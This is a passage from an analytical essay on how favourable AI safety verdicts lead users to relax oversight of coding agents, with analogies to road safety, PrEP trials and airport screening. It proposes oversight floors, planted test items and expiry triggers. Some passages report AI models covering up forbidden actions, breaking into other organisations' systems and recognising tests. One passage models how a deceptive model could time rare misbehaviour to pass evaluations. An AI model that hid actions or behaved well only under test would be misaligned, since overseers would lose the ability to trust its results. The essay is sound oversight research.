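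| Antilock brakes in Munich taxis | Taxi drivers | a | Within three years | Up to 100% | Yes, for the brakes |
| Safer stock cars | Racing drivers | a | Unknown | 18–34% | Probably, for the equipment |
| New levees | Builders and home buyers | s | Decades | About 8% in one calculation, possibly over 100% on empty land | Partly for construction, not for accreditation |
| Approved bank risk models | Banks | n and s | Days to years | Unknown | No |
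| Reliable automation | People supervising it | c | 20 minutes to a month | Unknown | No, experience was enough |
| AI in Polish colonoscopy clinics | Doctors | c | Within three months | Unknown | No |
| Tests of auto mode | Anthropic, then users | n, perhaps a and s | Under five months from preview to default | Unknown, perhaps 4–15% | Yes for the new default, unknown for wider use |
| Good alignment results for Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff | n, c and s | Within six weeks | Unknown | No |
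| Anthropic's "very low" risk rating | Nobody, as far as is known | c was already too low | No response | Does not apply | No |

The best measurements of the offset share come from road safety, where it is mostly small. Nobody has measured it properly for banks or AI, where exposure can grow much faster. Most road studies also looked at responses to equipment, which may differ from responses to an announcement that something is safe.

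Evans (1991) put 24 traffic changes on a similar scale in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*. Some improved safety more than engineers had expected, and others made it worse. For seat belt laws, Evans's estimate corresponds to an offset share between −20% and 10%. A negative share means people became more careful, perhaps because fastening a belt reminds them they could crash. Evans also thought the Munich taxi drivers had kept some of their safety gain, because the crashes that riskier driving caused were milder than the ones the brakes prevented.

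Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, likewise sees no scientific reason to expect collisions to return to their old rate. The response also varies between people. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which men cycled faster when wearing a helmet but women didn't, and another that found helmets made no difference to speed. So even when people on average offset only part of a safety gain, some groups can lose all of it.

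### What makes the response strong

A good result changes behaviour most when fear had been holding people back. At Nuro, engineers hated approving commands one by one, but Vorwerck reports that the company considered it too dangerous to skip approval. Auto mode removed that obstacle, and Kai Zhou said that nothing else made overnight runs possible. Users who had already turned off every check had no such fear, so a good result gave them less reason to change their behaviour.

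People also have to notice the change. Evans found no case in which drivers measurably responded to a safety change they couldn't see. Even visible equipment had little effect on their driving if it only made crashes less deadly, because most drivers rarely think about dying. Early Formula One drivers did respond to their chance of dying, which was high. Someone who uses an AI agent sees approval requests all day and almost never sees a catastrophe. Removing the requests will probably change that person's behaviour more than a lower estimate of catastrophic risk would.

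A painted crosswalk is much like a bare safety verdict, since paint can't stop a car. In a five-year study that Evans describes, cars hit 177 pedestrians in 400 painted crosswalks and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crosswalks, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high there. Evans thinks the paint gave pedestrians a false sense of security. But planners may have painted the crossings that were already the most dangerous, in which case the paint did less harm than these figures suggest.

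The response is stronger when the people who gain from it don't bear the harm. A driver who speeds up in a safer car saves time, while pedestrians and cyclists share the extra danger, as Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* points out. A company that dismisses its reviewers saves their wages, but its customers may lose the data.

People have another reason to cut oversight when it takes a lot of time or work. Suppose it takes ten seconds to read an approval request properly, and each agent makes one request a minute. One person can then supervise at most six agents, and has no time for anything else. Software limits also take work. Anthropic describes running agents in an isolated environment as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

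Competitors can spread the response to systems that haven't become safer. Suppose two companies' agents each cause 4 units of harm. The first company improves its agent, cutting its harm to 1, then loosens oversight, which raises it to 2. Its offset share is 33%. The second company loosens oversight to keep up, without having improved its agent, and its harm rises from 4 to 8. Total harm has gone from 8 to 10, but would have fallen to 5 if neither company had loosened oversight, so the combined offset share is 167%. An assessment of the first company alone would miss 4 of the 5 units of harm that looser oversight added.

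There is no evidence yet that this has happened with automated approval, but the products differ. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 5.83% of attempts to hijack an OpenAI model in that mode succeeded, while none succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. OpenAI has since released a new version. A customer who hears that "automated approval is safe" might not ask which product was tested.

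### What makes it weak

Fixed permissions limit how much people can let an AI system do once they trust it. Engineers at Nuro use their settings to block the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, whatever the classifier decides. Anthropic did not let Mythos Preview manage access controls, although it acknowledged that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic was worried about. A limit is less effective if users can remove it. Auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve sending a company's secrets outside the company, but a user can leave auto mode and allow it.

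Slow adoption makes the gain last longer, even if the offset share ends up the same. In the levee example, expected losses fell from $5 million a year to $1 million, then rose to $8 million after new building. If all the building happened fifteen years after the levee, the levee would have saved $60 million by then, and the extra losses would take another twenty years to cancel that saving. In the first AI agent example, harm fell from 4 to 1 and then rose to 10. If those figures are monthly and customers respond after three months, the agent will have prevented 9 units of harm by then, and the extra harm will cancel that gain in another six weeks.

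People also become more careful when they notice danger. Evans found that drivers were 2.35 times as likely to be seriously injured or killed in a collision between two small cars as in one between two large cars. Yet per registered car, collisions between small cars caused 30% fewer injuries and deaths. That implies about 70% fewer such collisions per registered car, though part of the difference may be that fast drivers prefer large cars.

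Companies can learn from failures in the same way. After its models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. But a single user may learn very slowly. If one session in 1,000 goes seriously wrong, someone who runs ten sessions a week will wait about two years, on average, to see one.

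### Three objections

Companies usually test a system because they want to use it more, so wider use after a good result is not a sign of failure. Suppose each session with the AI agent is worth 0.01 on the same scale as harm. The old model's 1,000 sessions were worth 10 and caused 4 units of harm, for a net benefit of 6. The new model's 5,000 sessions are worth 50 and cause 10 units of harm, for a net benefit of 40, so expanding was right even though total harm more than doubled.

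But the trial's estimate is still wrong at the new scale. Harm was estimated at 0.001 per session, but with fewer reviewers it is 0.002. If some customers use the agent for small jobs worth only 0.0015 per session, those jobs look worthwhile under the old estimate but do more harm than good. The people deciding how far to expand therefore need the new figure.

The second objection is that withholding good news also does harm. In HIV prevention, some people worried that users of PrEP, a medication taken to prevent infection, would give up condoms. *Give PrEP a chance* argues for moving on from the idea of risk compensation. Suppose condoms cut someone's chance of infection by 80% and PrEP cuts it by 95%. Condoms alone leave 20% of the original risk, and both together leave 1%. If the person starts PrEP and stops using condoms, 5% remains, so the offset share is 21%. A doctor who withheld PrEP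 to prevent this response would leave the person with four times as much risk.

Saying nothing about auto mode could have done similar damage. Anthropic found that the share of users with their own rules for automatically approving commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Keeping the test results private would have left more of these users without a working check. Publishing results can also reduce disagreement about a risk, which matters because the company that most underestimates the risk is likely to be the least cautious.

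These are good reasons to publish the news and make the safer option available. But if the PrEP user has stopped using condoms, a doctor who tells them that 1% of the risk remains is wrong by a factor of five. PrEP also doesn't prevent syphilis, so an estimate for HIV doesn't cover that risk.

The third objection is that some evidence comes only from real use. Anthropic replayed a week of real internal coding requests with Mythos Preview, but the model's worst behaviour was revealed later, in wider use. Anthropic then changed the training several times. Its monitoring found that earlier versions had clearly covered up forbidden actions in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and it found no clear cases in the final version.

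Suppose a model does something like this once in a million transcripts on average. A test of 100,000 ordinary transcripts has about a 10% chance of including a case, while ten million transcripts from real use would include about ten. Tests designed to provoke the behaviour could produce it more often, but only if somebody thinks of the right provocation.

This is a strong argument for expanding where mistakes are easy to undo, but a much weaker one where a single mistake could be catastrophic, because the company would get the evidence only as the harm occurred. Anthropic urged outside users not to deploy Mythos Preview where its reckless actions could do hard-to-reverse damage. A company that cuts monitoring as it grows also loses part of what it hoped to learn. Until it has collected and checked the new evidence, its old estimate applies only to the old conditions.

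### Where the analogies fail

An AI company with enough computers can start a million copies of a model overnight, while nobody can put a million new drivers on the road that quickly. The company can also change a default setting for all its customers on the same day.

Copies can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 drivers each have a 1% chance of making a dangerous mistake on a given day. About ten will make one, and the number will almost never exceed 25. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a model share a flaw, and there is a 1% chance each day that something triggers it in all of them. The average is still ten mistakes a day, but all 1,000 copies fail on one day in a hundred and none fail on the rest. If reviewers can stop fifty mistakes a day, they stop practically all of the drivers' mistakes but only 5% of the copies'.

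A clean record is weaker evidence of safety for copies of an AI system than for human drivers. A thousand drivers who each go a year without an accident provide a thousand fairly independent records, but a thousand copies may share a flaw that nothing has triggered yet. Banks with similar risk models had a comparable problem, because they all had to sell at once.

Copies in the same situation don't always behave alike. By thezvi's count, Anthropic's setup mistake gave models unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, but very few of those runs led to hacking.

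Unlike brakes, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic found evidence that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. If suspecting a test makes a model behave better, harm could rise after release even if nobody changed their behaviour because the model was declared safe.

Other differences make AI easier to manage. A suburb built behind a levee is hard to move, but with one update a company can correct a fault in every copy of a model it hosts or make manual approval the default again. Restoring human review takes longer if the reviewers have moved to other jobs or forgotten how to do the checks.

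## Testing a system under the conditions the verdict will create

A company that expects its customers to stop reviewing an agent's actions can test the agent without reviewers before announcing that it is safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem when a company wants to sell a drug without a prescription. Evidence that the drug is safe under a doctor's supervision isn't enough, because approval will remove the doctor. FDA's *Innovative Approaches for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2018) describes self-selection studies, which test whether people can tell from the label if the drug is right for them, and actual use studies, which show how they then use it. FDA also warns in its guidance that understanding a label doesn't predict what people will do. Customers may likewise fail to watch an agent even when they know it needs watching.

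### A verdict that stays true after its announcement

Suppose an agent would do 50 units of harm in every 10,000 sessions if nobody watched it, and watching a session prevents 80% of the harm. If people watch a share m of the sessions, the harm per 10,000 sessions is

h = 50(1 − 0.8m)

The company tests the agent with somebody watching every session, so m is 1 and h is 10. But customers decide how much to watch based on the figure the company announces:

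m = (announced h) / 50

When the company announces a harm figure of 10, customers watch only 20% of sessions and the true harm is 42. The company then corrects its figure to 42, but customers respond by watching 84% of sessions and harm falls to 16.4, so the new figure is wrong too.

The self-consistent verdict is about 27.8. If the company announces that number, customers watch about 56% of sessions, and the resulting harm is also about 27.8. Combining the two formulas gives h = 50 − 0.8 × (announced h), so the actual and announced harm are equal when h = 50/1.8.

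Repeated corrections converge on this figure because each new announcement falls on the opposite side of it, 80% as far away as the last one. But getting within 1 unit takes 13 corrections, or more than three years for a company that publishes a new figure every quarter. The company would converge much faster if it announced the average of its last figure and the harm it measured after announcing that figure. Starting from 10, this gives 26 and then 27.6.

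Customers may react more sharply. For example, they might watch nothing if the announced figure is below 15, everything if it is above 35, and a steadily rising share in between. Announcing 10 then produces a harm of 50, and announcing 50 produces a harm of 10, so replacing each announcement with the harm it produced alternates between the two forever. A self-consistent verdict still exists at about 26.7, and averaging each announcement with the resulting harm, starting from 10, approaches it through 30, 25 and 27.5. If all customers switched at a single cutoff, there might be no self-consistent verdict, as with the bridge that drivers avoid when they expect traffic.

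If the company's limit is 20, a self-consistent verdict of 27.8 is still too high. Suppose engineers halve the agent's unwatched harm from 50 to 25. If customers kept watching 56% of sessions, harm would fall to 13.9. But they watch less once they hear a lower figure, so the new self-consistent verdict is 17.9. The agent now meets the limit, and the offset share is 29%.

### Step 1: sort the measurements

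The company couldn't have worked this out from its single test, because it needed to know how the announcement would change people's monitoring of the system, and how that would change the harm. It can start by separating the measurements that depend only on the system from those that depend on how much people trust it.

| Measurement | What it depends on | Likely to survive wider deployment? |
|---|---|---|
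| A fixed model's behaviour on fixed inputs | The model | Yes, unless it behaves differently in tests |
| An automated monitor's catch rate on fixed actions | The monitor | Yes, wherever the monitor is running |
| Dangerous attempts per session | The model and the tasks people give it | Only if the tasks stay similar |
| Harm from each missed attempt | The model's abilities and permissions | Only if the permissions stay the same |
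| Share of attempts that people catch | Attention, workload and trust | No |
| Number of sessions | Customers' decisions | No |

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts should review them. Most of its ten examples are assumptions about the tests, such as that the evaluators have thought of every way a model could do harm. A company would need to add assumptions about people, such as "reviewers will keep reading every command".

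OpenAI has developed a way to measure the first row realistically. The method takes conversations that people had with earlier models, has a new model write the replies, and counts how often the new model misbehaves. OpenAI's *Deployment simulation* describes tracking 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about tool use. The researchers tested the method on four models using about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

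*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares these predictions with what happened after release. In 11 cases, the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In eight of them, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would still come out ahead in at least eight of 11 cases about one time in nine.

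The conversations came from people using earlier models, before they had heard anything about the new one. The method can therefore show how a new model handles the old work, but not how people will change the work or supervise it.

### Step 2: forecast the response

The company next forecasts how each of the less durable measurements will change. Records from earlier releases are a good starting point because they show how quickly customers added sessions, widened permissions and dropped approvals. The company can also ask customers what they would do after a good result, though their answers may predict their behaviour no better than a label test does.

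The forecast should be a range. In the example, the company might expect customers to watch 56% of sessions but think anything from 20% to 80% is possible.

Writing the forecast down before release also helps. OpenAI's researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they could see data from real use, so they couldn't adjust them afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* recommends treating safety evaluations as forecasts and scoring them after release. OpenAI forecast the model's behaviour, but a company could score forecasts of its customers' behaviour in the same way.

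### Step 3: test the expected and the worst plausible conditions

The company then tests the agent under the conditions it expects and under the worst ones it considers plausible. In the example, that means watching 56% of the sessions in one test and none in another. By the formula, harm should be about 28 in the first test and 50 in the second, compared with 10 in the original test. If the first test gives 40 instead, the formula is wrong, perhaps because people skip the long sessions, where most of the harm happens. The company can run the unwatched test on a copy of a customer's systems, provided it checks that the copy is isolated.

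The developer should base the worst case on its least careful customers, because an average can hide them. If half the customers watch every session and half watch none, the average harm is 30, but the harm from unwatched agents is 50.

A good verdict can also raise the rate of misbehaviour by changing the tasks people give the system. Suppose 90% of sessions are short, with misbehaviour in 0.1% of them, and 10% are long, with misbehaviour in 1%. The overall rate is 0.19%. If long sessions grow to half of the total after the verdict, the rate rises to 0.55%, almost three times as high. A company can estimate the new rate from old sessions by giving the long ones more weight. It has no old sessions for tasks that nobody has yet trusted an agent to do, so testers have to invent those tasks.

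### Step 4: report the risk for each set of conditions

The company can publish how the risk varies with the conditions and where it becomes unacceptable, instead of a single number. The last column of this table assumes a limit of 100 units of harm a month.

| Share of sessions watched | Harm per 10,000 sessions | Most sessions a month within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 100,000 |
| 75% | 20 | 50,000 |
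| 56% | 27.8 | 36,000 |
| 20% | 42 | 23,800 |
| 0% | 50 | 20,000 |

The verdict might then be that the agent is acceptable for up to 50,000 sessions a month if people watch at least 75% of them. If customers watch less than that, the verdict is still true but no longer applies to their use. The company still needs to forecast whether this will happen, because the harm occurs whether the verdict is false or just doesn't apply. It should also leave a margin for error, since each row is based on estimates.

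### Measuring how people respond

A staged release can show how people respond before everyone has the new system. The company randomly chooses some customers to receive it first, while the others stay under the old conditions as a comparison group.

Researchers used this design to study PrEP, the medication that prevents HIV infection. *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* (Dunn and Glidden, 2015) points out that the usual comparison with a dummy pill can't measure risk compensation, because participants don't know whether they have the real drug. *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* (McCormack, Dunn and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial that therefore told participants whether they were getting PrEP. The trial randomly assigned 544 people in England to receive it either immediately or after a year.

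Three people in the immediate group and 20 in the deferred group became infected, so the infection rate was 86% lower in the immediate group. That figure includes the effect of anything people did differently because they felt protected. There was some sign that more people in the immediate group had sex without a condom with ten or more partners, but no clear increase in other sexually transmitted infections.

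The trial enrolled only people who had recently had sex without a condom. Dunn and Glidden note that people who always use condoms might stop if they could get PrEP, and the trial couldn't detect that. A company that tested automated approval only on customers who had already stopped reading requests would likewise miss its effect on customers who still read them.

A comparison group may also end sooner than planned. The PROUD committee offered PrEP to everyone in the deferred group once the benefit was clear. A company that finds its new system much safer would have good reason to give it to the comparison group too, even if customers had not yet had time to relax their oversight.

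Companies can also randomly assign new users to different starting permissions. Some will change the setting, but companies should still compare users by the setting they were assigned. Otherwise, careful users who switch to manual approval would make manual approval look safer than it is.

To learn how much of the response comes from the announcement, a company can vary what it tells people. *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects* (Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues, 2015) proposes a design for drug trials that randomises twice. Researchers first randomly assign people a high or low chance of getting the drug and tell them which, then randomly decide who gets it according to those chances. This separates the effect of the drug, the effect of expecting it, and any extra effect of the two together.

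When Chassang and colleagues applied this idea to six existing antidepressant trials, one drug, paroxetine, seemed to work only in people who had been told they were likely to receive it. The evidence is only suggestive, because nobody had randomly assigned people to one trial or another. But it shows that holding people's expectations at one level can make a trial's results misleading.

An AI company could randomise the system and the message. Both messages should be true. One might give only the harm measured with full oversight, while the other also gives the harm without it. The results, in harm per 10,000 sessions, might look like this:

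| | Message includes harm without oversight | Message gives only harm with full oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 40 | 80 |
| New system | 10 | 20 |

The new system cuts harm from 40 to 10 if customers get the fuller message. With the shorter message, harm falls only to 20, which cancels a third of the reduction (an offset share of 33%). The shorter message does the most damage to customers who still have the old system, which matters if they hear the good news about the new one.

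It is usually better to randomise whole organisations than individuals, because colleagues talk to each other. The company also has to run this experiment before announcing the verdict publicly, because once the verdict is in the news, the comparison group will have heard it too.

### How many sessions it takes

These experiments need many sessions when the harm is rare. Suppose serious harm happens in one session in 10,000 under the old conditions, and the company wants to know whether the new conditions double that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, using the usual 5% standard for false alarms, it needs about 240,000 sessions in each group. If the rate did double, there would be an average of 24 cases of harm under the old conditions and 48 under the new ones.

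| Harm under old conditions | Increase to detect | Sessions needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 240,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 2.8 million |
| 1 in a million | 100% | 24 million |

These figures are based on the assumption that sessions are independent. If some users are much more careless than others, failures tend to cluster in those users' sessions, and the company needs more sessions.

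Medical trials have the same difficulty. McCormack and colleagues planned for 5,000 participants to detect a drop in the infection rate from 2.5 to 1.25 per 100 people a year. They got a clear answer from 544 because infections were far more common than expected. Dunn and Glidden cite a calculation that showing a new drug is at most 25% worse than PrEP could take a trial with 844 infections and about 19,000 participants, more than the drug's developers could realistically recruit.

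A large AI company might collect 240,000 sessions in a day, but it would have to let dozens of serious harms happen to get its answer. Even if 30,000 sessions pass without a serious harm, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate of serious harm is below about one in 10,000.

Measuring the parts of the harm formula separately often takes less data. If people's catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, the harm doubles. A company can detect that fall with about 200 fake dangerous actions in each group instead of 240,000 real sessions, and the fake actions don't hurt anyone.

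### Planted test items

Airports have tested security officers with fake threats for decades. *Threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. An officer who spots the item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was fake. The system records how many fake items each officer catches, and European rules require extra training for officers who catch too few.

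The fake items also help officers stay alert. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets, and look at fewer objects in each image, when targets appear in 2% of images rather than 50%. In a simulated surveillance task described in Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*, people missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent.

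Test items planted to measure reviewers' attention also affect it. If a company plants fake dangerous commands during a trial and stops after release, its reviewers will probably catch fewer real ones than the trial suggested. The company should plant them at the same rate in both periods.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether catching planted images of prohibited items predicts catching real ones. They compared how 728 officers at a European airport did on 1.2 million planted images over four years with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. An officer one standard deviation above average on the planted images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

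The officers found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted ones. If a company's reviewers catch 90% of planted commands but 79% of real ones, they miss 21% of the real commands instead of the 10% the company expects, and the company underestimates the harm by about half.

One reason may be that some planted items look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that officers considered 34% of planted images unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through solid objects, and others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as on top of a small purse. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) describes a later experiment and estimates that the share of planted items officers miss would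 rise from 11.7% to 12.8% if none were oddly aligned with the rest of the bag. This effect is small, so odd alignment probably explains little of the gap.

Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted items per officer were enough for a rough comparison between officers, as long as the items were hard enough. By the end of the four years, the comparison took 189 items, because most officers were catching nearly everything and their scores differed less. If someone reviews 200 of an agent's commands a day and 3% are planted, they would see 100 planted commands in about 17 working days. The company would have to keep replacing the planted commands that were easy to catch.

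Immediate feedback is also risky. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who only see planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that nothing was planted. Similarly, a reviewer who flags a dangerous command might approve it after learning that it isn't a test. Occasional surprise tests with delayed feedback would help.

The planted command must never run, as in Anthropic's study with paid testers. The company should also measure how many harmless commands reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted command but make the agent useless.

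### What the procedure can miss

People may behave differently when they know they are in a trial. Reviewers may read more carefully while the company is measuring their work, and customers who want early access may promise more oversight than they intend to provide. An attacker who finds a weakness during a small release has a reason to wait, because they may gain more by using it after the agent has spread to thousands of companies and fewer people are watching.

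The company also has a reason to forecast a small response. In the example, where the limit is 20, the agent passes with a harm of 18 if the company expects customers to watch 80% of sessions, but fails if it expects them to watch 56%. Both forecasts could look reasonable before release. Outside reviewers can ask for the evidence behind the higher figure, and a public record of past forecasts would show whether the company is usually too optimistic.

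Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem of forecasts changing the outcomes they predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies payment rules that normally reward honest forecasts. When a forecast can change the outcome, the best-paid forecast is generally not one that stays accurate after people react to it, even when only one such forecast exists. In the paper's simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common. A company could reduce the problem by asking for conditional forecasts, such as how much harm would occur if people watched half the sessions. That forecast wouldn't become false if customers then watched fewer.

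Models that recognise tests are harder to deal with. Kovařík and colleagues consider a company that runs 1,000 tests on a model, releases it only if it passes all of them, and then uses it 10,000 times. A model that misbehaves in 1% of cases, both in tests and in real use, has almost no chance of passing.

Suppose the model is trying to do as much damage as possible after release but can't tell tests from real use. Its best strategy is to misbehave about once in 1,000 cases. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it does harm about ten times. Testing still helps a lot because it often catches the model and forces it to behave well most of the time.

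If the model can always recognise a test, it passes every time and the results are no evidence of how it behaves in real use. Tests can be just as uninformative if real use only sometimes contains an unmistakable sign that it is real, as long as tests never contain that sign. The model can behave well until it sees the sign, and running more tests won't reveal what it does afterwards.

Replaying real conversations makes models less likely to recognise a test. In OpenAI's simulations, models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as they did in real use. But conditions that don't exist yet, such as an agent running a company's payments unsupervised, have produced no conversations to replay. Testers have to write those scenarios, and Sheahan and Carroll note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) that models may recognise hand-written prompts as tests.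 A company could get more realistic evidence by first giving the wider permissions to a few customers whose systems it can restore from backups. That wouldn't work for actions that backups can't undo, such as payments or emails.

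## Conditions, expiry and re-assessment after the verdict

A verdict such as "acceptable for up to 50,000 sessions a month if people watch at least 75% of them" only helps if somebody notices when use goes outside those limits and can bring it back within them. Customers can break the limits within weeks without telling anyone.

The company therefore needs a written *operating range* that states the scale, permissions, tasks and oversight the verdict covers, with limits it can measure. The company can learn from usage records that a customer watched only 40% of sessions, but nobody can show that this broke a condition as vague as "use with appropriate supervision".

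### An oversight floor

An *oversight floor* is a minimum level of checking that nobody may lower just because the system has a good record. The agent in the previous section causes h = 50(1 − 0.8m) units of harm per 10,000 sessions when customers watch a share m of them, and customers watch less when the company announces a lower harm figure. If the software won't run unless customers watch at least 60% of sessions, harm can't exceed 50 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) = 26 units, whatever the company announces.

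| Announced harm | Share customers would choose to watch | Harm without a floor | Harm with a 60% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 42 | 26 |
| 26 | 52% | 29.2 | 26 |
| 42 | 84% | 16.4 | 16.4 |

With the floor, a verdict of 26 is self-consistent. The company also no longer has to predict how customers will respond to each possible announcement. It can test the agent with 60% of sessions watched, because watching more sessions only lowers the harm.

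But the company's limit was 20, so it needs a floor of 75%. It also needs to limit the number of sessions, because a floor caps only the harm per session. Reviewers also have to watch properly. If they get bored and prevent only 50% of the harm in the sessions they watch, instead of 80%, harm at the 60% floor is 35.

If watching a session takes ten minutes, raising the watched share from 20% to 60% adds 667 hours of watching per 10,000 sessions and prevents 16 units of harm. Whether about 42 hours per unit is reasonable depends on the harm prevented, since it is very little time to save a customer's only database but a lot to prevent the corruption of a few files.

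A floor becomes harder to defend as the agent gets safer. If engineers cut the unwatched harm from 50 to 5, preventing one unit takes about 417 hours. Lowering the floor may then be right, but the agent's good record isn't enough to justify it, because people were watching while it earned that record. The company should first test the agent at the lower level.

People can also watch the riskiest sessions first. In the earlier example, 10% of sessions were long and ten times as likely to go wrong as the short ones. Watching all the long sessions and about 16% of the short ones covers 60% of the misbehaviour with only 24% of sessions watched. People should pick the short sessions at random so that they notice if short sessions become riskier.

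Software can do some of the checking, but that takes resources too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

### Expiry dates and triggers

The looser conditions that follow a safety verdict continue until somebody objects, unless the verdict has an expiry date. In that case, they end on that date unless somebody renews the verdict.

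In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker ran another trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 because withdrawing the approval was slow. If the approval had been set to expire unless the trial succeeded, the drug would have been off the market during those years.

A verdict's expiry date should depend on how quickly use could exceed the verdict's limit. If an agent starts at 25,000 sessions a month, has a limit of 50,000, and doubles its use every three months, the verdict should last three months at most. After a year, use would be eight times the limit.

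Short intervals also have drawbacks. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That is a reasonable argument, but the longer interval also gives use of the system twice as long to grow between tests.

A *re-assessment trigger* is a change, named in advance, that suspends a verdict until the system is assessed again. Changes in operating conditions make better triggers than accidents do, because reported harm can fall while actual harm rises. Suppose people report harm only in the sessions they watch. When they watch 75% of sessions, they report 7.5 of the 20 units of harm per 10,000 sessions. When they watch 20%, actual harm rises to 42 units per 10,000 sessions, but they report only 2.

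A trigger can also depend on a forecast. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. A document dated one day earlier stated that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. A company that waits for a measurement may act only after the change has happened.

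Somebody also needs the authority to act when a trigger is met. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, someone from another team writes a dissenting report, and any senior reviewer can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If a new flaw might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI must start a plan for pausing all affected runs. The guidelines cover training, but a company could use the same arrangement for a system its customers already have.

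### Does wider use of an unchanged model trigger anything?

The rules that apply to leading AI companies include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, now at version 3.4), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties. They also include Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (the table lists the September 2025 version), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California's SB 53.

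| Rules | Closest clause | Does wider use alone trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | New analysis when a public model is significantly more capable, or an internal model significantly riskier, than those already analysed | No for customers' use, unclear for internal use |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | New assessment after a significant change in deployment conditions | Possibly |
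| OpenAI's governance framework | Updated report if a model's use materially increases risk | Yes, for models under the EU's AI Act |
| Google DeepMind's framework | New assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better | No |
| EU code of practice | Updated report if a material change in use undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Public report on a new or substantially modified model | No, though developers regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use |

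Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which could cover wider use that didn't trigger a re-assessment. But each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If use changed the day after that date, about seven months could pass before the next report covered the change. Claude Code's auto mode went from an optional preview to the default in less time than that, under five months.

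Anthropic has to publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. It isn't clear whether this would apply if staff gave an already analysed model much more freedom. But risk reports have to cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, so the requirements depend partly on how a model is used.

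The policy is stricter about reduced oversight. When a risk report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to the description or report noteworthy deviations, usually in a later report, and it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Removing most of the reviewers would count as a deviation if the report had described them, but running ten times as many sessions might not, even though it could do just as much harm. The duty also doesn't help with safeguards that were never running, such as the filters missing from the contractor platforms.

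OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives three examples of changed deployment conditions: allowing customers to fine-tune a model, releasing its weights and adding significant features. Growth in use isn't among them, but it might count if it made the existing safety report inapplicable. An internal group decides unclear cases.

Under its governance framework, OpenAI documents foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold, which is close to a written operating range. Every six months it decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if their capabilities haven't materially changed. The regular check could therefore miss the added risk when a model is just as capable as before but has ten times as many users.

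These rules mainly cover severe harm. The governance framework, for example, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An agent that deletes one customer's database falls far below that level, so companies need their own conditions for ordinary failures.

### Medical devices and self-driving cars

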